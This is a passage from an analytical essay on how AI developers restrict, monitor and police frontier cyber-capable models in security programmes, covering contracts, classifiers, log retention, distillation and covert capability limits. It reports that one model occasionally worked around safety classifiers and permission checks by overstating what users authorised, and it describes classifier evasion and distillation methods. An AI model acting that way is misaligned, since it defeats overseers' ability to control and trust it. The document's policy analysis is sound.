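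Outsiders also do not know whether those contracts contain a non-compete clause. Anthropic's standard ban would normally apply, but large customers often negotiate their own contracts. OpenAI openly states that if a company has signed its own enterprise agreement, that agreement governs instead of the standard one. A rival might have negotiated a weaker ban than an ordinary customer has, or the developer might have insisted on a stricter one because it was worried about the rival.

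### Three cases

The published terms of Anthropic and OpenAI give a fair idea of what a rival may do, though Google's own contract may differ. The table applies these terms to three members, assuming each uses a model it received through a security programme.

| | Clearly allowed | Clearly forbidden | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, scanning its browser | Finding and fixing flaws in Chrome | Collecting answers in order to train Gemini | Using the flaws found as a test for Gemini |
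| A security vendor, improving a product it sells | Fixing flaws in the product's own code | Letting customers question the model through the product without approval | Using the model's analysis to make the product better at its job |
| A cloud company, hardening the systems on which it trains models | Closing a route into those systems | Asking the model to make training faster | Fixing a flaw that also interrupts training |

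Google's ordinary scans are the easiest to judge. Chrome is Google's own product, and fixing a flaw in an existing browser is hard to describe as building a competitor to Claude.

The terms become harder to apply when Google reuses the results. Suppose Mythos finds 500 flaws in Chrome, and Google's AI researchers run Gemini on the old code to see how many of the 500 it finds. They would not be training Gemini on Mythos's answers, but they would learn where Gemini is weak and could then train it to do better. Under OpenAI's wording, this looks quite like using output to develop a model. Under Anthropic's, Google could again say that it accessed the model to secure Chrome. Neither company's ban mentions such comparisons.

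The security vendor's case is difficult in a different way, because customers use the vendor's own products. Anthropic counts work on a member's own products as internal, but work on "a product [customers] use" as external. The help page's older definitions suggest a sensible reading. The vendor needs approval if customers use something it built on the model, but not if it only used the model to repair its product before selling it. A vendor falls between these cases if it has Mythos analyse new malware, then writes detection rules from the analysis and ships them to customers, who benefit from the model's answers every day without using it themselves.

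Anthropic's non-compete clause makes the vendor's position even less certain, because Anthropic sells its own code scanner, Claude Security, which it advertises in *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. On a plain reading, a vendor that used Mythos to design a better code scanner would be building a competing product. Yet Anthropic has knowingly admitted security vendors to its programme, including ArmorCode, so it evidently does not treat all their work as competition. A careful vendor would ask for written approval before relying on that. Under OpenAI's narrower ban, the vendor could freely improve an ordinary scanner, but would need to be careful if it trained a model on the OpenAI model's answers and sold it.

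A cloud company that hardens its training systems is doing security work on its own infrastructure, which both developers allow. They have good reason to, because a thief who broke into those systems could steal a powerful model. The work helps the company build competing models only indirectly, by protecting the systems it uses to train them.

Some security fixes also improve training, however. Suppose the model reviews the program that assigns training jobs to chips and finds a memory error. The error crashes a training run every few days, and an attacker could use it to take over the machine. A patch would fix both problems. The purpose limit allows the patch, and it is doubtful whether either non-compete clause forbids it. If engineers then ask the model to make the same program run faster, that is no longer security work. The purpose limit forbids it, and the developer need not prove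 anything about competition.

A cloud company may itself be reluctant to have Mythos review its training code, because that requires sending the code to a competitor. Anthropic's standard terms treat the code as the customer's confidential information and forbid Anthropic to train on it, but the cloud company would then be the one relying on its rival to follow them.

### Confidentiality and the change of May 2026

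At first, Glasswing's terms also required partners to keep their findings inside the programme, according to Quartz. This fitted badly with the programme's purpose, because many organisations run the same software. If a large hospital group learned of a flaw in a system that small hospitals also used, the terms could have stopped it from warning them.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, raised this objection in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. According to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*, he gave the example of a large hospital or utility with Mythos access, which he said should be free to warn smaller organisations that run the same systems. Banks had a similar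 problem, because smaller banks depended on firms like JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named launch partners, for news of flaws in shared software.

Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced a change on 18 May, the day Gottheimer released the letter. Anthropic had begun telling partners the week before, so the letter cannot have been the whole cause, though lawmakers and others were already pressing for a change. Partners could now generally say they belonged to Glasswing. They could also share findings, advice, tools and code from the programme with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press or the public.

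Partners using the new permission must still follow the norms of responsible disclosure, under which people who find a flaw allow time for a fix before they publish details that attackers could use. A member may warn a small hospital privately, but should not publish a working exploit for a system that the hospital has yet to patch.

American Banker described the old restriction as a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which Anthropic disputes. Its spokesperson told Reuters reporter Babu that "there was never a specific Glasswing NDA", and that partners had asked for confidentiality protections, which Anthropic put into the agreements they signed. Partners wanted assurances before they shared sensitive findings, and worried that attackers would target them if their membership became known. The name matters little, because a confidentiality clause in a larger agreement can restrict what a member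 discloses as much as a separate NDA can.

Anthropic's account of who asked for the restriction is plausible, but it explains only part of it. Under Anthropic's standard terms, a customer's prompts and answers are the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic may not pass on but the customer may share with anyone. A rule that kept partners from sharing their own findings therefore probably came from the special Glasswing agreements. Microsoft would want Anthropic and the other partners to keep quiet about flaws in Windows, but it is less clear why it would ask for a rule that stopped Microsoft itself from warning people. Perhaps partners exchanged findings and accepted one rule for everybody, but confirming that would require the text of the agreements.

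The rule's practical effect on disclosure is also uncertain. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos found in a version of its Firefox browser released on 21 April, and described them publicly in May. On 13 May, Palo Alto Networks published 26 vulnerabilities in a single advisory, though it usually publishes fewer than five a month. Firms can hardly avoid some disclosure when they patch their own products, since customers need to know what to install. The restriction probably did more harm where a member found a flaw in someone else's software, or in a system it shared with organisations outside the programme.

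The looser rule also makes the non-compete clause slightly easier to get around. Once a member publishes code that Mythos helped to write, an AI developer outside the programme can train on it, because the contract binds only those who accept it. But a rival could learn far less from published patches and reports than from querying the model directly, so letting members warn others seems worth the small added risk.

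Gottheimer urged OpenAI to make the same change. OpenAI's published addendum does not stop members from sharing what they find, but the company's 2025 services agreement forbids either side from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. A member could therefore warn a hospital about a flaw, but might need OpenAI's consent before announcing that it had found the flaw through the programme.

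## Monitoring members' use

A developer can enforce its terms only if it finds out when a member breaks them, and most of the evidence it can get comes from the member's requests and the model's answers. Anthropic requires a record of both from most members. But when a member reaches Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, a competitor of Anthropic holds the record.

### One request, from account to review

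A tester at the penetration-testing firm from the earlier example asks Mythos for an exploit for the OpenBSD flaw, to check whether the firm's own firewalls are still vulnerable. The request comes from a workspace where the firm's administrator has turned on Red Team Access. Anthropic ties each approval to one organisation's account and to the uses described in the application, according to an approval email it sent in September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). The tester would get no special access from a personal account.

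The request then goes to the classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a two-stage process for the public version. First, a probe, which reads the model's internal activity as it processes text, screens all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged traffic, and the system uses its output and the probe's to decide whether to block the conversation. The probe presumably goes first because running a second language model on everything would take a lot of compute. When the system blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead.

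Anthropic can detect a member's request without blocking it. *Claude Mythos #2*, by the blogger thezvi, described the plan for Glasswing's first partners in April, under which probes would monitor their use but not block any exchanges. The current programme blocks some requests, depending on the tier, but the tester's tier permits exploit work. The September email, which predates the three tiers, said that ransomware and the servers through which attackers control hacked machines would stay blocked for every member. Members still have permitted work blocked by mistake, and the email pointed them to a form for reporting this.

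Anthropic stores each request and answer, normally for 30 days, and automated systems examine them alongside the member firm's other traffic. One exploit for OpenBSD is ordinary work for a tester, but forty exploits for hospital equipment in a week would look odd from a firm that said it tests banks, even though the tier permits each request.

By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. If the automated systems flag one, one of a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and the access is recorded in a log that reviewers cannot alter, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

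The reviewer may still be unable to tell whether the tester did anything wrong. If the firm has just won a contract with a hospital group, for example, the proof would be in a document Anthropic has never seen, so the sensible next step is to ask the firm. Google Cloud describes a similar step on its own platform, where staff may contact the customer for clarification before suspending anyone. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI says its monitoring of GPT-6 Astra can stop potentially unauthorised activity, which suggests that it can sometimes step in before a person reviews the case.

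### How often the filters are wrong

Classifiers make two kinds of mistake. They flag harmless requests, which are called false positives, and they miss harmful ones.

The most widely reported figure on false positives is that Fable 5's safeguards handed over to the weaker model in under 5% of sessions, as The Hacker News (2026) reported in June. This counts correct blocks as well as mistakes, so fewer than 5% of all sessions were mistakenly blocked. But the figure doesn't show how often the safeguards interrupted legitimate security work, because most sessions have nothing to do with security. If 40 in every 1,000 sessions were legitimate security work, the safeguards could have interrupted all 40 and the overall rate could still be under 5%.

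SC Media reported that the safeguards blocked every offensive task in tests where nobody tried to get around them. When Anthropic's automated attackers tried, they succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that the test tasks were mostly simple and said it had not yet seen an attack succeed on more realistic ones.

Anthropic has adjusted the balance between blocking harmless requests and missing harmful ones more than once. When it brought Fable 5 back after the June suspension, it acknowledged that a new classifier flagged more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. By September, the system card described Fable 5.1 as having fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards still triggered more readily than those of Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 also lets anyone look for flaws in source code, but it still blocks the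 same search in compiled programs (finished software without readable source code) because attackers more commonly work that way. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it also blocks a hospital technician who wants to check a device whose maker won't release the source.

All these figures describe the filters applied to public users. A restricted-access programme would benefit more from knowing how much permitted work its monitoring flags and how much forbidden work it misses. Anthropic would find the missed work hard to measure, because an authorised attack and an unauthorised one can produce the same text.

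Anthropic also can't rely on the model to make up for what the classifiers miss. According to the system card, Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. In Anthropic's internal use, Mythos 5.1 also occasionally worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This and similar behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, but it means that a record of a forbidden action doesn't by itself prove that the member requested that action.

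### Tracing a request to a person

To investigate an odd request, Anthropic needs to know who sent it. An API key doesn't reliably identify the sender, because it works for anyone who has it. If ten testers and two automated scanners share one key, the record shows all twelve as a single user. If a thief copies the key, the thief's requests appear under that user too.

Replacing keys every seven days limits how long a stolen key works but doesn't reveal who used it. Anthropic is therefore phasing keys out of the programme. Claude Console already requires workspaces in the two higher tiers to turn keys off, and Defense Access will follow in mid-December. Anthropic recommends replacing them with Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the member's existing login system and receives a short-lived credential. Each scanner can then have its own identity in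 the record.

Separate workspaces make it easier to tell what a request was for. A member cannot turn on the programme in its default workspace, and its administrator is supposed to add only the people who need it. A request unrelated to security, such as a hospital's fundraising letter, would stand out among requests about malware. Companies on a Team plan don't have this separation, so their security work is mixed with everyone else's emails and spreadsheets, and an unusual request is harder to notice.

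Managed devices mainly help the member firm. If Anthropic asks about the forty hospital exploits, the firm can examine the tester's laptop to find out whether the tester or an intruder sent the requests. Anthropic cannot inspect the laptop, so it has to rely on the firm's account.

### Why monitoring needs stored data

Many businesses that handle sensitive information buy AI services with zero data retention, meaning the developer agrees to keep no record of prompts and answers. The developer's filters can still analyse each exchange as it happens, after which the developer discards it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

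This works for a request that is obviously harmful on its own, but not for the forty hospital exploits, because the first thirty-nine are gone by the time the fortieth arrives. It also makes stolen accounts harder to spot. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent attempts at misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. A thief using a member's account looks like the member until someone compares the thief's behaviour with the account's normal use.

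In its Service Specific Terms, Anthropic reserves the right to keep and review records of customers' use of Covered Models, its name for models capable enough to need extra safeguards. The clause expressly overrides any earlier promise of zero data retention. The policy took effect on 9 June, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists each version of Fable and Mythos since then. Glasswing had been running for two months by that date, so any records of its members' early use depended on their own agreements. The Cyber Verification Program's retention rule also applies to members' use of Opus and Sonnet.

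Retaining records is particularly risky for security work. A month of a member's conversations with Mythos may contain dozens of unfixed flaws and working exploits for them. Anyone who broke into that store would get much of what the programme is meant to keep from attackers. Anthropic limits the danger by deleting most records after 30 days and letting eligible customers control the encryption keys, but keeping no records would be the safest protection against a break-in.

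Anthropic has temporarily exempted some customers from data retention on Fable, mainly those whose privacy or regulatory duties make retention difficult. An organisation with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use every model in the Cyber Verification Program with zero data retention, as long as the work is internal. Classifiers still examine its traffic in real time, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if it finds misuse. But without stored conversations, Anthropic is much less likely to find misuse that builds up over many requests. Its help pages do not name the exempt organisations, so outsiders cannot tell whether any are rivals.

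### The plan to let customers hold the records

Anthropic intends to replace the exemptions with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it announced in September after consulting more than 100 customers. The customers included major US banks, many of which must follow strict rules about who may see client information. As of early December, the system was not yet generally available.

Under the plan, a customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or the use of stolen credentials. They send any alerts to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Customers choose which of these options to use. Anthropic doesn't charge for them, but the cloud company bills for storage.

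This arrangement works well for a bank. The bank wants to catch an employee who misuses Mythos or a thief who has stolen a login, and its staff know far better than Anthropic's reviewers what normal work there looks like.

Monitoring that sends alerts to the member would be much weaker against a member that breaks the terms on purpose. If Google decided, as a company, to use Mythos for something the purpose limit forbids, Google would receive the alert and hold the evidence. Anthropic's announcement does not say whether Anthropic would also learn that its systems had raised an alert. If it did, it could at least ask questions when a member's alerts piled up, but otherwise it would depend on the member to report itself.

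### When the hosting cloud is a rival

Under Anthropic's terms, the technology it supplies to Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform gives it no access to what customers write there. For Covered Models, however, customers agree that Anthropic may process their data from those clouds. Anthropic can use this contractual right only if the cloud company provides a way to share the data.

Amazon's position has changed twice this year. In April, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* said that Bedrock stored no prompts or answers, that no human reviewed them, and that AWS might give model developers only anonymised statistics. In June, customers using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had to choose a setting that sent their prompts and answers to Anthropic, to be kept for 30 days with human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS's *Data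 retention* now describes that setting as a legacy option that shares nothing. AWS keeps the records of Fable use in its own systems for up to 30 days, and its own staff do any human review.

Anthropic nevertheless states that Bedrock "doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags", which the Cyber Verification Program requires by default. This seems to contradict AWS. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic wants its own reviewers to see the flags, or at least wants a process that AWS has not yet built for members. For now, only members with an exemption from data retention can use the programme on Bedrock, which is odd because they are the customers who leave no record. Anthropic plans to admit others once Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready.

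Google's platform lets Anthropic monitor more of members' use. Members must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use, and Google Cloud rejects requests to models that require sharing if the setting is off. Google keeps logs of every prompt and answer for up to 30 days. Both Google and the model's developer run automated tools on the logs, and Google's staff may assess what the tools flag. Anthropic says the stored data stays in Google's cloud, so sharing presumably lets Anthropic's tools examine it there. As recently as August, Google Cloud mentioned only its own automated tools and did not support the Cyber Verification Program.

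| How a member reaches Claude | Who holds the record | Who may read flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic, or through Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Amazon Bedrock, under its rules for Fable | Amazon | Amazon's staff |
| Google's Agent Platform | Google, with sharing to Anthropic | Google's staff, and possibly Anthropic's |
| Any route, with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (planned) | The member, if it chooses to | The member's staff |
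| Any route, with zero data retention | Nobody, unless the member keeps its own | Nobody outside the member |

Claude Platform on AWS is a separate service from Bedrock. Customers access it through Amazon, but Anthropic handles the stored data as it does for its direct customers.

These arrangements make Amazon and Google partly responsible for policing Anthropic's customers. Google's documentation says that it monitors use to ensure that customers follow Anthropic's commercial terms, which include the ban on building competing products. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* also allows review for breaches of "any other contract terms such as use restrictions". Google's staff could therefore end up investigating whether a start-up had used Claude to build a rival model, even though Google builds such models itself. They might do this honestly, but they have little commercial reason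 to investigate thoroughly.

Monitoring is hardest when the member is also the cloud provider hosting the model. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* mentions that Amazon has used Mythos. If Amazon's engineers used it through Bedrock under the rules that AWS applies to Fable customers, Amazon would hold the records of its own use, and its employees would review any flags. If Google's engineers used Google's platform under its customer rules, Anthropic's tools could examine the shared logs, but Google would run the system that produces them, so Anthropic would have to trust that they were complete.

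The published rules are for customers, and the contracts between Anthropic and its hosts are private, so the companies may have agreed to stricter terms. The route that Amazon's and Google's own engineers use also does not appear to be public. The simplest protection would be to require rival members to use Anthropic's direct service, where Anthropic keeps the record. They would dislike this because it would give a competitor a month's worth of their unpatched flaws.

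Other developers accept similar limits. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, and uses it only for automated checks, according to AWS's current *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. If each request in a series looked innocent, AWS would have no records of them to compare. For the version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser cyber safeguards, Google may keep logs for 30 days inside the customer's own environment. Customers who have negotiated a master agreement with Google Cloud are exempt from human review by default. Google therefore reserves less power to inspect large customers' use of its own model than their use of Anthropic's.

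### What the records leave out

Even a complete record of a member's use covers only its conversations with the model. Suppose Anthropic holds every request that Google's engineers made while searching Chrome for flaws. Anthropic can see the code they submitted, the 500 flaws Mythos found and the patches Mythos suggested. It can also see which accounts made the requests and when, and whether someone suddenly started asking about a competitor's browser.

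Anthropic cannot see Mythos's answers once they have left its service. A Google engineer may paste them into the company's internal bug tracker, where the team that trains Gemini could read them. The same engineer may learn from Mythos how to organise a search for flaws, then move to the Gemini team and build something similar from memory. Neither act would appear in Anthropic's records, and the second may not even breach the terms. The cyber classifiers would not help, because they detect attacks and the engineer's requests were all legitimate security work.

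Training on Mythos's answers also becomes harder to prove as time passes. If a member trains a model on year-old answers, Anthropic will have deleted its own copies of ordinary, unflagged exchanges about eleven months earlier. Even if a court ordered the member to hand over the new model's training data, Anthropic could not easily compare it with what Mythos had written.

It is also unclear how far Anthropic may use the records it does have against a rival. The Covered Models clause allows "safety reviews", and Anthropic's explanations of it mention espionage, extortion and attempts to get around safeguards. Searching the same records for signs that Microsoft is building a competing product would protect Anthropic's business, which is hard to call a safety purpose. Anthropic's general terms or a private contract might provide a better basis for such a search. Google's addendum avoids the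 question for customers on its platform by including use restrictions among the things reviewers may check.

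## Stopping rival members from using a model to build their own

Anthropic would have to look for different evidence in the records depending on the kind of rival. An AI developer, a cloud company, a chip maker and a security vendor want different things from Mythos, and they could get some of them without making any suspicious requests.

### What each kind of rival could gain

Some members fit several descriptions. Google develops Gemini, hosts Claude on its cloud and designs its own AI chips.

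| Kind of member | Possible gain beyond defence | Trace in the records |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer, such as Google or Microsoft | Help with AI research | Clear, often from one request |
| | Answers to train its own model on | Present, but looks like heavy scanning |
| | Knowledge of what the model can do | None that stands out |
| Hosting cloud, such as Amazon | Knowledge of how customers use the model and what it costs to run | None with Anthropic, since the cloud learns this from its own systems |
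| Chip maker, such as Nvidia or Broadcom | Help designing AI chips and the software that runs on them | Visible, but a security check of the same designs looks similar |
| Security vendor, such as CrowdStrike | Better scanners and detection rules | Looks like permitted work |

Research help is the easiest to recognise. If a Microsoft engineer asks Mythos how to spread a training run over more chips, a reviewer can see from that one request that it isn't security work. Knowledge of the model is much harder to police. A Google engineer who spends a month hunting for flaws with Mythos learns where it succeeds and fails, and how much computing power a hard problem takes. The engineer can then tell colleagues what Gemini should be able to do next, even though every request was proper.

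A rival now learns less from membership than it once did. In April and May, non-members could not use a Mythos-class model. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Any rival can now pay to use Fable and study how it writes code or does mathematics, so membership mainly reveals the security abilities that Fable's filters block.

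A security vendor's gains come mostly at other vendors' expense, so Anthropic has little reason to object unless the vendor's product competes with Claude Security.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A rival that wanted Mythos's skill at finding flaws would gather a lot of code and send it to Mythos piece by piece. It would save each answer with the code, discard the wrong answers, and train its own model to give the remaining answers when shown the same code. The rival's model could acquire much of the skill, though it would not be a copy of Mythos, and the rival would not have to work out how Anthropic produced that skill.

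The price would not stop a large company. If the rival sent 100,000 pieces of code of 10,000 tokens each and got answers of 2,000 tokens, the input and the answers would each cost $10,000 at Mythos 5's launch prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The model's reasoning would increase the total, perhaps severalfold, but Google spends far more than that on training data.

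All of these requests would appear in a complete record. But Google also sends Mythos a lot of code when it scans Chrome, and gets flaws and patches back. A reviewer might notice code that doesn't belong to Google, or requests for long explanations that nobody fixing a flaw would need. A patient rival would avoid both signs by keeping the answers from scans it had to run anyway.

Anthropic has already faced distillation attempts from outsiders. Its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities for competing models in authoritarian countries. Anthropic worried that someone could release the resulting models without safeguards, so it gave Fable 5 a classifier that passed suspected distillation requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

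Anthropic also hides the model's raw reasoning. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, its guide for developers, customers of either model receive only a summary of the reasoning or nothing. This makes distillation less effective, because a rival could otherwise train on the reasoning as well as the answers. It is also one of the few technical defences that clearly cover Glasswing's members. But Anthropic can't hide the answers, because defenders need to see the flaw and the patch.

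### The hidden safeguards of June 2026

Anthropic tried to stop research help more directly. When it launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it limited the model's usefulness for what it called frontier LLM development, meaning work on the most advanced large language models. It gave three examples:

- pretraining pipelines, the systems that take a new model through its first and largest stage of training
- distributed training infrastructure, which spreads training over many machines
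- the design of machine-learning accelerators, the specialised chips that AI runs on

These safeguards were secret, whereas Fable's other new filters told users when they passed a request to Opus 4.8. According to the original text of the system card, quoted at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Fable would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic listed three ways to weaken the answers. It could modify the prompt, for example by adding an instruction the user never saw. It could use steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activity towards some kinds of answer and away from others. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of weights that a developer can switch on for chosen requests.

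An engineer who asked Fable to improve a training program might therefore have received a plausible answer that was worse than the one Fable could have given. According to a passage reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic expected the measure to have little other effect on the model's behaviour. Anthropic reported that earlier prototypes of the measure had led to repeated failures of reasoning and apparent distress in the model, but it found no increase in distress with the version it launched.

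Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on an individual organisation could have been much larger than that average. For example, a laboratory that worked on training software every day could have received weakened answers all week.

Objections began within hours of the launch. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that they came from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic as well as from open-source researchers who don't. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models for research in an underhand way. Behnam Neyshabur, who previously co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the model would become "a bit dumb" about the AI part of research on Alzheimer's disease.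 He probably exaggerated the reach of safeguards aimed at frontier language models, but because the safeguards were secret, a medical researcher who got a poor answer couldn't rule them out as the cause.

Anthropic backed down the next day. It said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API users would receive a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) gives the company's explanation for originally hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to build. It could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. The company called its choice the wrong tradeoff and apologised.

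The explanation makes some sense, since someone who sees a block can reword the request until it goes through. But secrecy also prevents honest users from reporting mistakes, which makes a low false positive rate hard to confirm. A hidden safeguard could do worse damage in security work, where a defender who received a deliberately weakened code review might conclude that the code was safe.

The system card's changelog records the replacement on 11 June, two days after the launch. The new text describes classifiers and a visible fallback, and no longer includes the 0.03% estimate. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters. It kept the restriction itself, which Willison had hoped it would drop.

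The restriction still applies to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes it as covering a narrow set of tasks, including distributed training, accelerator design and kernels (low-level programs that run calculations on a chip) for certain non-standard chips. Blocked requests now fall back to Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback.

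API customers must set up the fallback. Otherwise, the request fails and returns a category identifying the reason. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the category for frontier models. Anthropic charges for refusals in this category even if the model has written nothing, which it says helps disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. It considers the charge acceptable because it had measured few false positives in the category as of September.

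### Whether the limits applied to Glasswing members

Anthropic's descriptions of Mythos 5 conflict on whether it keeps Fable 5's limits on AI development. The launch post calls it the same model as Fable 5 "but with cyber safeguards lifted", which suggests that the other limits remain. The developer guide says it has Fable's capabilities "without the safety classifiers", which suggests that the limits on AI development were removed too. The system card describes these limits as applying to Fable 5, and where Anthropic discusses the risk of other AI developers using its models, it mentions only that the limits make Fable less attractive for AI development.

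Glasswing members probably never had these limits on Mythos 5. The developer guide is the most specific of the three descriptions, because programmers need to know which model may refuse their requests. It is weaker evidence about the first two days, when Fable gave worse answers instead of refusing. Members also could not have discovered a hidden safeguard by using the model.

It is still unclear whether Anthropic's limits on AI development apply to Mythos. In September, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 relaxes certain safeguards for vetted users, naming those for cybersecurity and life sciences. Its current help page on AI-development limits covers only Fable models. Its list of models with classifiers that refuse requests includes no version of Mythos, but it also leaves out Fable 5.2, so it may be out of date.

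If Mythos lacks the limits, Anthropic restricts its weaker competitors more tightly than its strongest ones. A start-up that pays for Fable is blocked when it asks for help with training infrastructure. Google's engineers could ask Mythos the same question and get its best answer, with only the contract and monitoring to discourage them.

### When a security fix also speeds up training

Anthropic could add the same filter to Mythos, but it would interfere with real security work. For example, the memory error described earlier both crashes training runs and lets attackers in. If each crash wastes four hours and one happens every three days, patching the error closes a way in for attackers and also recovers more than 5% of the company's training time.

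Fixing a security flaw in a competitor's training infrastructure can also help the competitor train its models. A classifier that blocks such work leaves the flaw open, while one that allows it helps the competitor. Neither greater accuracy nor a perfect record of the engineer's intentions would solve this, because the same few lines of code have both effects. The developer has to decide in advance which of the two outcomes it would rather accept.

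Other cases are hard only because the classifier has too little information. An engineer could ask Mythos to check slow training code for memory errors when the real aim is to have the code rewritten. A bug report or crash log would make the security purpose more believable, and a request to keep going after the flaw was fixed would make it less so.

Anthropic prefers to block too much on Fable rather than too little. Its checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a file of training code can trigger a block even if the user asks only about a flaw. Opus 5 then answers instead. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests it reported in September, so an AI company could get a weaker security check of the machines that store its most valuable models.

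It seems better for a security programme to allow too much than too little. Saving a few per cent of training time would help a company like Google only modestly, while thieves who stole a frontier model from Google could use it without any safeguards. Anthropic could still block requests that are only about speed, such as a request to speed up a kernel that has no flaw to fix.

### Other ways to limit a rival's gain

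Narrower tools, such as the Claude Security scanner, would prevent some of these gains because they don't let users converse with the model. A rival that had only the scanner could not ask for research help and would learn less about how Mythos works. It could still save every flaw and patch as training data. Its red team would also lose the ability to build exploits, which it needs to find out how far an attacker could get.

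A second approach is to separate the staff. Google could give access only to security engineers who do no AI development, keep Mythos's answers where the Gemini team can't open them, and make engineers wait before they move from one team to the other. Law firms use similar barriers when they act for clients with opposing interests. The 25-user limit in Specialized Access would help by keeping the list of names short. But the barrier would divide some teams, because Google DeepMind also builds Google's security agent, CodeMender. The people best able to use Mythos may be the ones building its competitor. Anthropic also can't see inside Google, so it would have to trust Google to maintain the barrier.

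An outside auditor could check whether a rival was using Mythos to build its own models. Like a company's financial auditors, it would have access that a competitor could never get. It could compare the list of users with the staff of the AI teams, inspect where the answers went, and search the training data of new models for Mythos's output. To allow that search, Anthropic could give the auditor a fingerprint of each answer before deleting it. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal the text itself. A rival could defeat simple fingerprints by rewording the answers before training. It would also resist opening its training data to anyone, because that data is among an AI company's most closely guarded secrets. An audit would probably do more to deter careless copying than to catch a rival that took care to hide it.

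The most thorough option is a neutral operator, an organisation that builds no AI models and runs Mythos for members. Google would send its code to the operator and receive a list of confirmed flaws with patches. Google would never query Mythos directly, and Anthropic would never see Google's code. This would suit AI training systems especially well, since their owners have good reason not to show them to Anthropic. The operator could also refuse to pass on requests for faster code or long explanations that aren't needed for a repair.

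This arrangement would be slow and expensive, though. The operator's staff would have to understand unfamiliar systems well enough to tell a real flaw from a false alarm, and Google's own engineers would do this better. The operator would also hold unpatched flaws from several of the world's largest technology companies, which would make it a very attractive target for attackers. The arrangement would not end distillation either, because the member would still receive the flaws and patches.

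The developers' published rules do not appear to require separate teams, audits or a neutral operator for rivals. For ordinary products such as Chrome, separate teams with an audit of where the model's answers go seem like the best compromise, because security engineers can still use the full model. A neutral operator makes more sense for the systems rivals use to train their models, where both sides have more to keep secret and there is less code to check.

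### Safety or commercial advantage

Anthropic defends its limits on AI development mainly as a safety measure. In the system card, it worries about speeding up other developers who build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it is unsure how serious this risk is. It argues that a classifier mostly restrains people who would ignore Anthropic's terms anyway. Anthropic also thinks its model is unlikely to undermine research inside another AI company, but it can't monitor the model's behaviour there nearly as well as it can inside Anthropic.

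Anthropic also makes a national-security argument for the limits. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that gets the most out of them. The limits are meant to stop adversaries from using Claude to catch up, for example by optimising their own chips. This argument supports blocking a Chinese chip designer, but it is a poor reason to block Nvidia or Google, which account for much of the lead that Anthropic wants to protect.

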